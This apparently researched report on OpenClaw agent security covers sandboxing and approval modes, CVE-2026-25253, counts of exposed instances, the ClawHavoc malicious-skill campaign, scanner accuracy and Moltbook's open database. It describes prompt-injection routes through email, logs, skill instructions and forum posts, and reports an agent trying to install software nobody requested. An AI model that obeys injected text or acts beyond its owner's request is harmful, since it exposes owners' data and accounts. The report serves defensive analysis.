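Restricting an agent's network access to a short list of addresses limits where it can send data. Docker, the company behind the container software, demonstrated this with OpenClaw and a model running on the owner's own hardware, so that requests to the model didn't have to leave the machine. Its engineers had to write a bridge script of about 20 lines because OpenClaw's runtime ignored the usual proxy settings. A programmer could do this easily, but many owners couldn't. A mail assistant may need only two addresses, but an agent that compares hotels has to open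 pages nobody could list in advance. And if the mail service is on the list, an attacker can still ask for the data by email.

### Fewer rights and shorter-lived logins

Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task requires. An agent that archives newsletters, for example, needs permission to read, label and move mail, but not to send it or run commands. OpenClaw's tool policy lets an owner remove tools, and a denied tool stays unavailable inside the sandbox too. This is stronger than instructing the model not to use a tool, because the harness blocks the call even if text in a newsletter leads the model to attempt it.

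However, the policy allows or blocks tools by name and does not examine their effects. If an owner forbids the file-writing tool but allows shell commands, the agent can still write files through the shell. The January security page suggested a more careful arrangement, in which one agent with few or no tools reads untrusted material and passes a summary to the main agent. This should block crude attacks, because a hostile instruction can do harm only if it carries over into the summary, but the main agent still reads text that an outsider has influenced.

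Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login works. In OpenClaw's cloud workers, which do coding tasks on throwaway machines, each job gets its own credentials, which expire after ten minutes. The worker holds no permanent login for the model, GitHub or a cloud provider, and the gateway makes the model calls for it.

A hijacked agent can misuse an account while its login is valid, without stealing the credentials. Even a login that expires after ten minutes leaves enough time to forward some invoices. Many personal accounts use logins that last for months, and owners can shorten them only if the service allows it. Masking passwords and fetching them from 1Password is easier for home users than shortening logins. This keeps the passwords out of the transcript, but not the contents of the accounts they open.

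### Asking the owner first

An owner who is asked "Send these invoices to an unknown address?" can stop an attack that got past every other safeguard. But if the agent asks about every small choice, the owner will soon approve requests without reading them or turn the prompts off.

In *Safer Than YOLO*, OpenClaw's developers concede that "YOLO", their setting that runs commands without asking the owner, is too blunt for everyday use. They offer an optional "auto" mode as a compromise. It immediately runs commands on an approved list. For any other command, a second model receives a short description and may allow a single run if the risk is low. It refers uncertain cases to the owner. The second model can be stronger than the first, so an owner could use a cheap local model for ordinary work and pay for a stronger one only when a command needs review.

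This should reduce the number of questions substantially, but the announcement gives no figures on how often the reviewer is wrong. The reviewer receives the command, the working folder and some technical details, but not the owner's original request. It can recognise a command that would erase a disk, but it is much less able to tell whether the owner wanted a particular file uploaded, because a legitimate upload and a theft can look identical. The developers sensibly instruct it to treat the command's text as untrusted data, but because it is a language model, text written by an attacker may still mislead it.

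The approvals also apply to shell commands, but the acts most owners can't reverse are sending a message, paying a bill or deleting mail, which an agent can do through other tools. Requiring approval only for irreversible acts would mean fewer questions about more important things. Someone would have to decide in advance which acts are irreversible, and that depends on the owner, since a newsletter one person can safely delete may be evidence another needs to keep.

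### Does a confined agent stop being useful?

The developers describe the lack of prompts as "intentional UX" (user experience), and they want to protect people "without taking away operator choice". Their position reflects a common objection to every remedy above, which is that people install OpenClaw because it can act freely, and that a confined agent is just a more complicated chatbot.

The objection is strongest for open-ended errands. To find a hotel, check the family calendar, negotiate by email and pay, an agent needs access to private data and unfamiliar websites, and a way to send information. It can't complete the errand without all three, so the owner can only accept the risk or take over some of the steps.

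Many tasks need less access. Sorting mail needs no shell commands. Programming needs a project folder, some downloads and perhaps a test database, all of which fit in a container. OpenClaw's developers built the cloud workers for this kind of work, which suggests that a coding agent is still useful when isolated. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* describes a hosted OpenClaw that blocks all commands on the host until the customer lists the permitted ones. United Nations University gives each user a separate workspace, and reports that this removed an obstacle to adoption because people could sign in and start within about a minute. Both organisations are describing their own services, so they aren't neutral judges of how useful those services are, but they do show that a confined version can be easier to start with than the original.

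No one has yet directly compared an open agent with a confined one, for example by giving both the same hundred errands and counting how many each completes. How many fewer errands a confined agent would complete is therefore a matter of opinion. The difference would probably be small for mail and code and large for travel and shopping.

Letting owners choose is a weak argument for leaving the sandbox off by default, because they would have the same choices if it were on by default and easy to turn off. Those who never open the settings would then get the safer option. The developers say they may make auto mode the default if it proves useful. They have already gone further for organisations by letting an administrator require a sandbox for everyone in a given role. Commands then fail if no sandbox is available.

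## How security flaws are found and fixed after release

The sandbox and the approval prompts protect an owner only if outsiders can't switch them off. In every version of OpenClaw before 2026.1.29, which came out in the last days of January 2026, an outsider could do so if the owner clicked a bad link. This flaw is CVE-2026-25253. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.)

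### From report to patch

The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* credits the security company DepthFirst with finding the flaw in late January. Owners manage the gateway through a web page called the control panel, and a crafted link or malicious web page could steal the token the panel uses to log in. With that token, an attacker could change the agent's settings and run commands on the owner's computer (remote code execution). According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the project's own advisory, closing the gateway to other machines didn't prevent the attack, because the owner's browser made the connection for the attacker. The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. It would have been rated 9.8 if the attack hadn't required a click.

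A small fix now requires the owner to confirm a new gateway address before the control panel connects. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* dates the patched version to 29 January, and The Hacker News (2026) to 30 January. The US government's vulnerability database published its entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), on 1 February. Owners therefore had two or three days to update before the database publicly described the flaw, although anyone who compared the old and new code could have worked it out sooner. The fix came quickly for a project that was still recruiting maintainers that week.

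Many owners did not update in time. The security-ratings company SecurityScorecard reported 12,812 exposed instances that were open to remote code execution. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates that report to 9 February, 11 days after the patch. Techzine reports that most of the copies SecurityScorecard found were running older versions. By that date, attack code was public for this flaw and for two others fixed in the same release, one in the Mac app and one that let commands escape the Docker sandbox.

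The share of owners who had not patched is hard to estimate from this count. SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses, and 12,812 is 32% of the first number and 45% of the second. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that 63% of observed deployments were vulnerable, which presumably includes other weaknesses or uses a different total. The scan also missed every copy that was closed to the internet, though the flaw affected those too. Their owners had been careful about the gateway and may have updated faster, but a scan can't show whether they did.

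Some people installed old versions of the software after the fix was released. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz describes scans by the security company Bitsight in which the number of copies identified as Moltbot kept rising after the final name change, to OpenClaw. He could not find the cause, but it may have been tutorials written a few days earlier. These copies worried him because versions from before that change could run without a login.

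### How many copies were exposed

The earliest report of exposed instances in MITRE (2026) dates from 25 January, when a researcher found hundreds of control panels on the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of exposed instances then rose from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. The highest claims came later in February. Penligent's *Over 220,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed to the Internet* collects reports of 135,000 and then of more than 220,000, both of which trace back to a live dashboard. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that the count was much lower by the end of March.

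| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Method | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Bitsight | scan of the default port | 679 |
| 31 January | Censys | title of the control panel | 21,639 |
| 8 February | Bitsight | running total of daily scans since 27 January | 31,674 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | icon of the control panel | 40,214 |
| later in February | SecurityScorecard | live dashboard | 135,000 |
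| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys data | software fingerprint on four ports | 63,070 |

Bitsight's two figures imply that the number of exposed instances grew about 47-fold in 12 days, doubling every 2.2 days. At that rate there would have been a million by about 19 February, several times the highest number anyone claimed.

The calculation also overstates how fast the number of live copies grew. Cruz, who gives the later figure as "more than 30,000", explains that it includes every distinct instance seen on any day of the period. That total still counts copies that people tried for an afternoon and deleted, whereas the 679 were all seen on a single day. Censys found even faster growth with a different method, so the surge was real, but the figure of 2.2 days should not be treated as exact.

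The project's name changes made its control panels harder to count. Censys's published search looks for panels titled Moltbot or Clawdbot, so it would have missed any that already had the new name. SecurityScorecard also began with a title search, which found 24,034 instances. By the end of its investigation, it was identifying panels by their icon and had found 40,214. At least some of the increase must come from the better search, though Techzine describes it as exposure growing "in real time".

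The same copy can also be counted more than once. SecurityScorecard's total averages 1.4 instances per address, and only 23,505 of them showed an active control panel. In a running total like Bitsight's, a copy that moves to a new address may look like a new one. Some counted copies may be decoys that researchers set up to imitate a vulnerable gateway and watch attackers. Cruz quotes a team whose decoy received its first probes within minutes. A scanner can mistake a good decoy for a real installation, and it isn't clear how many ended up in the totals.

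The companies that publish these counts sell security products and get publicity from high counts, though that doesn't make the counts false. Cruz debunked a widely shared map of OpenClaw installations because the distribution looked wrong to him, and Censys pointed out that most of the panels it found still required a token. Penligent advises readers not to argue about whether the figure is 40,000 or 220,000. That is sensible for a company checking its own network, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone tracking whether the problem is getting better.

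The situation probably improved in the spring, though nobody can say by how much. CyberDesserts calculates a fall of 53% between February and 31 March by comparing SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 exposed copies with Censys's count of 63,070. The two companies use similar techniques but different tools, so part of the fall may reflect differences in measurement. A copy also drops out of the count when its owner closes the port, even if the software hasn't been updated. About half of the remaining copies were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies.

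The University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (2026) estimated on 3 February that OpenClaw had 300,000 to 400,000 users. The Censys count from three days earlier would be roughly 5% to 7% of that, but the true share was probably higher because the estimate is based on downloads, which overstate the number of users. Security Boulevard's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* (2026) reports that attackers hijacked exposed servers and made them part of a network for scraping websites. SecurityScorecard's finding that 549 exposed instances correlate with earlier breaches is weaker evidence that attackers exploited OpenClaw, because it doesn't show that the breaches happened through it.

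### Did the default setting open the gateway?

SecurityScorecard blamed the software, claiming, according to Techzine, that the gateway was open to other machines by default. VentureBeat made the same claim. But Censys describes the local setting as the default, as does TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*, which draws on research by the company Oasis Security.

Cruz gives the most convincing account because he went through the setup himself. During setup, users choose whether the gateway listens on the local machine, the whole network or a private network. People who rented a cloud server and wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere chose the whole network. The browser connection then failed with a security error, and the error message included a setting that would bypass it. After changing that setting, they still needed a password or token, but OpenClaw accepted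 the single letter "a". Others kept the local setting and opened the gateway through a reverse proxy.

Except in the container images, the owners opened the gateway, so SecurityScorecard's general claim is wrong. The developers still share the blame because they let people choose a one-letter password for a program that can read their mail, and they included instructions for bypassing a protection in the error message.

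### Sorting real flaws from noise

After the viral week, OpenClaw's maintainers had more security reports than they could easily read. Between 10 January and 30 April, they received 1,309 advisories, or about 12 a day. They published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 that their senders had marked critical, only 14 survived review. Steinberger complains that a CVE against OpenClaw has become a "career trophy", and that many people report the agent for running commands, which is its intended function.

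He has a point, but the maintainers judge these reports by their own rules, which can exclude real dangers, as they do with prompt injection. In February, OpenClaw's security policy also excluded exposure to the public internet. Large vulnerability counts from outside the project also call for caution. Security Boulevard mentions an audit that found over 500 vulnerabilities, but doesn't name the auditor or say how many were confirmed.

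Uninvited outside researchers did much of the useful early work. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort describes how his security company found 15 flaws by mid-February and helped fix them. Endor Labs reported another six that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. Several of these existed because the program failed to check its input at any stage. Eye Security found a flaw more specific to agents. Outsiders could write text into the log files of an exposed copy, and because the agent reads its own logs when something goes wrong, the text could work as a prompt injection.

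Oasis found the most serious of these later flaws, which it named ClawJacked. A malicious web page could guess the password of a gateway on the visitor's computer and take control of the agent. The gateway allowed unlimited guesses from local connections and approved new devices on them without asking the user. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) reports that OpenClaw issued a fix in less than 24 hours, on 26 February. This was the second browser-based attack in a month to bypass the local-only setting, which suggests a mistaken assumption about what "local" means more than an isolated error.

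*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines security problems reported by users and developers. The researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and used two language models to pick out those that might concern security. People then read the 1,218 candidates and kept 162. They also kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues that had a security label. The researchers matched the reports to a standard list of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types. Most concerned access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection or unsafe execution of commands.

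Programmers already know most of these problems from other software, but the agent makes them worse by connecting them. In one example the researchers reconstructed, each step is reasonable on its own: an owner asks for help with a faulty project, the agent opens the configuration files to look for the cause, and a password from one of them ends up in its answer.

The researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit the 521 instances, so these are not proven vulnerabilities. The Reddit total could also be far too low. The team checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no security reports, but with a sample of that size, up to about 1.5% of rejected posts could still be security reports. Across some 24,000 rejected posts, that could be more than 300 reports, twice as many as the study kept. The mix of weaknesses is therefore more informative than the count. Of the 180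 GitHub issues, 137 were closed when the researchers collected them, though maintainers can close an issue without fixing anything.

### The first broad audit

In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started a programme to examine important open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), AI models search for flaws, and security engineers check the results before the maintainers receive them. Trail of Bits gives each chosen project patches and about a week of one engineer's time.

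OpenClaw's blog lists a broad Trail of Bits audit under this programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's recap dated 21 September, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, and none was critical. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 fixed everything that needed action.

According to the summary, the auditors repeatedly found that permissions got lost over several steps. The program might check whether a request was allowed and then act on something other than what it had checked. If an owner withdrew someone's access, a task already under way could carry on with the old rights. This hardly matters for an ordinary web request, which is over in a second, but an agent can work on one task for hours. On 26 September, stack.watch listed a similar flaw in ClawHub that let someone who had published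 a skill for an organisation still take control of it after losing their rights there.

The absence of critical findings is encouraging, particularly after the flaws of January and February. The audit found 24 flaws, but it was short, and the few people who did it may have missed others, even with their tools. It was also not fully independent. Trail of Bits is a separate company, but OpenAI, its partner in the programme, supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger.

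### How late the review came

The table counts days from the day the code was first published. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) helps date the viral week, because it reports over 85,000 stars "in about a week" as of 29 January.

| Date | Event | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger publishes the code | 0 |
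| 10 January 2026 | OpenClaw's count of security advisories begins | 47 |
| about 22 to 29 January | viral week | 59 to 66 |
| 29 January | patch for CVE-2026-25253 | 66 |
| 1 February | public entry for CVE-2026-25253 | 69 |
| mid-February | AISLE describes its uninvited review | about 83 |
| 22 June | OpenAI announces Patch the Planet | 210 |
| 21 September | ClawBeat reports the Trail of Bits results | 301 |

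The first review came about 12 weeks after release if AISLE's search counts as one, or up to 301 days after release if only a broad audit with the project's cooperation counts. The program was already famous for 235 of those 301 days. The audit must have ended somewhat earlier, since its fixes were out by the time of the recap. Either way, the public was using the program before it was reviewed. People had been filing advisories since before the viral week, but reporting one flaw is not the same as examining the whole system.

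### What makes the later steps faster

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the developers privately and waits for a fix before publishing. This worked well for the ClawJacked flaw. It depends on the developers having someone who can tell real reports from false ones, which is difficult at 12 reports a day. OpenClaw's written trust model speeds up this sorting.

Paying for reports might attract better researchers, but it could also have brought OpenClaw even more worthless reports. In February, the project had no bug bounty and no budget for one, and asked people to send fixes instead. Steinberger points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which ended its bounty in January after receiving too many reports that sounded technical but contained nothing exploitable. A small project probably gains more from a sponsor that pays experts to check findings and write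 patches, as Patch the Planet does, than from paying strangers per report.

None of this protects an owner who doesn't install the fix. Automatic updates would help most, but owners turn them off if an update breaks their agent. OpenClaw had this problem. Its blog has a post about a "rough week" around two releases in April and a later one on updates that keep a working agent intact. Automatic updates also let anyone who takes over the publishing account send hostile code to every owner at once. OpenClaw now publishes releases with a verifiable record of where they came from. On the most cautious update channel, the updater checks the exact package and stops if the data don't match.

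OpenClaw's extended-stable channel is for people who want security fixes without new features. *On the Road to LTS* explains that a new line starts each month and receives fixes copied back from later versions. The first was 2026.6.33, and the audit fixes went into the July line. The developers describe this only as a step towards long-term support, which is fair because they guarantee each line for just one month. If a company needs six weeks to test an upgrade, support for that version could end before testing is finished.

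Update channels don't help if an owner has forgotten about a copy. Cruz notes that anyone can try OpenClaw on a rented server for about five dollars. A copy that nobody updates stays on its original version until someone remembers it or stops paying for the server.

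## How add-ons are published, abused and checked

Adding a skill can give a stranger control of an OpenClaw agent, even if the owner installs every update. At first, hardly anyone checked the skills on ClawHub. It had fewer than 2,000 when it opened in January 2026 and nearly 50,000 by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

### From an author's folder to someone else's agent

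To publish a skill on ClawHub in January, an author needed a GitHub account at least a week old and a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which holds the skill's name, description and instructions. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, describes the account's age as the only restriction on publishers. Other people could find the skill in the catalogue and install it with one command, without anyone at ClawHub having approved it.

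Unlike an ordinary software package, which contains code that other programs call, a skill can do harm through its instructions alone. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, give the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets and whose last step is to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". An antivirus program has no malicious code to recognise, because the instruction that causes the theft is written in ordinary English.

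In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out two further weaknesses. Once a user approves a skill, the permission lasts, and the standard for skills doesn't require agents to limit a skill to the resources it lists as necessary. ChatGPT's 2023 plugins were much more restricted. They ran on their publishers' servers and had to pass a review before entering the store, but few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

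Agents can also install software that their owners never chose. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that confused ClawHub's command-line tool with a similarly named package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, and installed the wrong one. In another test, they installed a skill called "update" and asked the agent only to check a version. The agent tried to install an unrelated trading program but failed because it lacked administrator rights. Two scanners had already marked the skill as suspicious, but the warning never reached the agent.

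### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub, a supposed trading bot for the betting site Polymarket, to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of them, or about one every four minutes if the uploads were spread over the whole day.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, was using an OpenClaw bot that regularly fetched new skills. He and the bot checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Koi Security's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of them to what seems to be a single campaign, which the company named ClawHavoc and disclosed on 1 February.

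The skills had names such as solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro, and up to 700 lines of professional-looking documentation. A "Prerequisites" section listed a supposed helper program that users had to install first. Windows users got a password-protected zip file, which antivirus scanners could not inspect. Mac users got a command to paste into the Terminal. Anyone who did so ran the malware directly on the computer, so OpenClaw's sandbox would not have stopped it.

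On Macs, the command installed Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals system and browser passwords, Telegram chats, documents, SSH keys (logins for other machines) and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record keystrokes.

The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's file of API keys to an outside address. Two Polymarket skills worked as advertised, but also gave the attacker a command line on the owner's computer whenever the agent searched the market.

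By 5 February, Antiy CERT had found at least 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts in ClawHub's history. Koi Security had counted 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills. Antiy's count includes packages that ClawHub had already removed, which may explain why it is higher.

### What a limit per publisher would have done

The account hightower6eu published 677 of the 1,184 packages, or 57%. A second account published 390, so the two together published 90%. If ClawHub had allowed each account ten skills, the same twelve accounts could have published only 74. The attackers would have needed 119 accounts, each at least a week old, to publish all 1,184. GitHub accounts are free and a patient attacker could prepare them in advance, but preparing 119 takes considerably more work than preparing twelve.

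A fixed limit would also affect honest authors. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the 15 largest publishers on two other marketplaces supplied 11.3% of the skills it audited, an average of more than 200 each. A limit that starts low for new accounts and rises with their record would be fairer, and would still have stopped an account from publishing 354 skills in a day.

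ClawHub could also reject copies of existing skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, but only 193 remained when Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from their test data. Attackers could defeat a check for exact copies by changing a few words, but the check needs very little computation, and these attackers had mostly left their copies unchanged.

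### Downloads are not victims

Koi Security and Antiy CERT counted malicious skills, not the people whose data the attackers stole. Antiy found 60 packages from one account still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* gives almost 7,000 downloads for hightower6eu. These counts, like OpenClaw's own download figures, can include repeat downloads. In the main campaign, a download did no harm unless someone also followed the fake installation step.

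Tencent reports 247,000 confirmed installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. Neither figure appears in Koi Security's report. The installation figure may well be a mix-up, because OpenClaw also had 247,000 GitHub stars on 2 March. Both figures are best left out of damage estimates until someone traces them to a source.

The campaign probably had real victims. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found one of the campaign's servers still in use more than three months after its exposure, and criminals have little reason to maintain a server that earns them nothing. Attackers also kept using skills elsewhere. Li and colleagues mention a July 2026 campaign that reached over 1.7 million installations and collected login keys from developers' machines.

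### What "26% vulnerable" means

In their audit, Liu and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of community skills, the most widely quoted figure about the safety of skills. They collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025, so the figure doesn't describe ClawHub. After they removed duplicates, very short files and skills in other languages, 31,132 remained.

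A rule-based scanner and a set of text filters picked out 12,847 candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each candidate in context, which left 8,126. To check the method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing its results. The method found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged eight others.

"Vulnerable" covers malware, careless programming and habits that could become dangerous. Nearly half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the whole sample) had only minor problems, such as installing whatever version of another package is newest. Another 8.1% of the sample were ambiguous, and 5.2% had serious patterns, such as hidden instructions or code that collects passwords, which Liu and colleagues consider strong signs of malice. But when they examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear evidence of bad intent in only 23.

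A stricter test gives a far lower number. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills, narrowed them to 4,287 candidates and confirmed 157 as malicious after running them in a sandbox. Yang and colleagues later reviewed those 157 and agreed that 95 were malicious, roughly 0.1% of the original sample. They judged 34 of the others harmless.

About a quarter of skills on those marketplaces therefore had something worth fixing, and perhaps one in a thousand was malicious. The malicious share may be higher, because such samples miss skills that had already been deleted. It can also change very quickly, as on ClawHub, where a few accounts pushed it to 12% within days.

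### How well the scanners work

After ClawHavoc, Steinberger added a reporting button, and ClawHub began to hide any skill that three different users had reported. This depends on users noticing the problem, and three accounts could presumably get a legitimate skill hidden. ClawHub then added VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, and ClawScan, its own scanner. In June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. By November its scanners included NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and a rule-based engine of its own, according to Yang and colleagues.

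Two tests measured how many malicious skills these tools miss and how many harmless ones they flag. Hossain and colleagues used 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills from ClawHub in June. Yang and colleagues used 886 malicious and 591 harmless ones, many of them written for testing. The ranges cover results with three language models.

| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
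|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Hossain and colleagues | 63 of 78 (81%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| ClawScan | Hossain and colleagues | 49 of 78 (63%) | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| ClawHub's rule-based engine | Yang and colleagues | 820 of 886 (93%) | 0 of 591 |
| SkillSpector with a language model | Yang and colleagues | 6–31% | 7–22% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yang and colleagues | 12–20% | 7–14% |
| skill-vetter, which no marketplace uses | Yang and colleagues | 5–8% | 6–31% |

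Together, VirusTotal and ClawScan missed at least 34 of the 78 skills. They did worst on prompt injection, where ClawScan flagged three of 19 skills and VirusTotal none.

The June results need some caution because the label "malicious" is applied loosely to part of the set. Hossain and colleagues saw clearly harmful behaviour from only six of the 78 skills in their sandbox. One of their examples of "memory poisoning" is a program that fails to check its input, which is a vulnerability and not evidence of an attack. Some of ClawScan's 49 misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as malicious.

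The researchers' own tool, SkillVetBench, flagged all 78 harmful skills and none of the 22 harmless ones. But when they changed the model inside it, the share of skills it flagged ranged from 35% to 95%. If they used the same 100 skills for that comparison, the version that flagged 95% must have flagged at least 17 of the harmless ones.

False alarms are a bigger problem on a real marketplace than in a test, because most real skills are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, skill-vetter with its best model would catch 93 of them but also flag about 620 harmless ones, so almost nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. Owners who see a warning that often will soon ignore it.

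More than a third of the false alarms analysed concerned access to passwords or local settings. One scanner, for example, blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued the key. In most of AI-Infra-Guard's misses, the language model detected the threat but then classified it as harmless. Clearer instructions to the model improved skill-vetter in eight of nine settings, so some of these errors can be fixed.

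Cost is not much of an obstacle either. At the study's prices, using AI-Infra-Guard to check all 85,130 skills that the researchers found on ClawHub would cost about $400 with the cheapest model and $47,000 with the most expensive.

Different scanners also flag different skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. This doesn't show that VirusTotal is more accurate, because ClawHub's rating may partly depend on it. But the results are consistent with VirusTotal recognising known malware and SkillSpector looking for risky instructions.

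Attackers can also design skills to evade the scanners. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One had 22 megabytes of filler in its documentation, more than many scanners will read. The security company JFrog had described this skill publicly in March, but it was still available in mid-May. Another reused the fake prerequisite from ClawHavoc almost unchanged and received a "Pass". OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

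*MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously unknown malicious skills in three marketplaces, including ClawHub, that already had checks. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that a clean rating doesn't mean a skill is harmless.

### Signatures, verified publishers and waiting periods

A digital signature lets an agent check that a skill came from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since. This would help if someone tampered with a popular skill before it reached the user. It would not have stopped ClawHavoc, because hightower6eu could have signed all 677 packages. A signature covers only the files in the package. Unit 42 describes a financial adviser skill that fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's website every time it ran. The publisher could change the advice after installation without changing the signature or the scan result.

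Verifying publishers means linking each account to a real person or organisation. A banned attacker then can't simply return under a new name, so verification works better against mass uploads than signing alone. But it excludes honest authors who want to stay anonymous, and it doesn't show whether a verified author writes careful code. Popularity is only a weak indicator of that. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars were vulnerable, compared with 46.1% of the rest.

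ClawHub's one-week rule delayed new accounts, but an attacker could register and wait. Delaying each new skill would be more useful. ClawHavoc's mass upload came one day before Koi Security disclosed the campaign, so even a three-day delay would have kept most of those skills from users, provided researchers could inspect them in the meantime. Urgent fixes to existing skills would need an exception, which attackers who had taken over an account could exploit.

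People could not have read every new skill during such a delay. ClawHub gained about 520 skills a day in the first half of February. Researchers labelling skills for Liu and colleagues took 15 to 30 minutes on each. At that speed, ClawHub would have needed 16 to 33 full-time reviewers every day, including weekends. Human review is more realistic if it is limited to skills from new publishers, or to skills that ask for passwords or tell users to download another program.

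npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, met much of this earlier. Both let almost anyone publish, and researchers have found hundreds of malicious packages on them. Koi Security recognised the same methods on ClawHub, including misspelled versions of popular names, of which ClawHavoc had 29 based on ClawHub's own. Checks for copied packages and lookalike names should therefore carry over well. Scanners built for code carry over less well, because part of a skill is ordinary language, and Liu and colleagues note that an agent loads skills according to the task, which leaves a person fewer chances to look at them first.

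## What happened on Moltbook, the social network for agents

Moltbook reached its users as a skill whose instructions could change after installation. An owner gave an OpenClaw agent the site's instruction file, and the agent registered with a single request that needed no login. The owner then claimed the agent by confirming an email address and posting on X. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the file contained instructions for the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat. At each visit, the agent fetched a second file from Moltbook's server and worked through it as a checklist, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The site looked like the discussion forum Reddit, with topic communities, threaded comments and votes. People could read it but were not supposed to post.

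Accounts differ on how often agents returned to Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives an interval of four hours or more, and Zerhoudi and colleagues give 30 minutes. Archived copies of the checklist show that Moltbook shortened the interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, which explains most of the difference. On 30 January, Schlicht had already said it was about half an hour, but he may have been thinking of OpenClaw's own default.

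With this design, Moltbook did not have to ask owners again before steering any agent that followed the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files with activity on the site. When Moltbook rewrote the checklist around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48%. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist.

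*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports one post on the site on 27 January, 44 the next day and about 7,400 on 30 January. Schlicht wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site, and that AI built it from his vision for the architecture.

### The open database

The security company Wiz browsed Moltbook as an ordinary visitor would and within minutes found a way into its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the website's code contained a key to the database. This is normal with Supabase, the hosting service Moltbook used, as long as the database has rules about what each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set any, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in the database.

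The database held the API keys of 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. An outsider with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent. Some of the conversations also contained OpenAI API keys, so the fault at Moltbook exposed accounts at OpenAI too.

The ability to change posts was probably more dangerous than the leak. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post that thousands of agents would read on their next visit. Unlike Moltbook itself, those agents had access to their owners' files and accounts.

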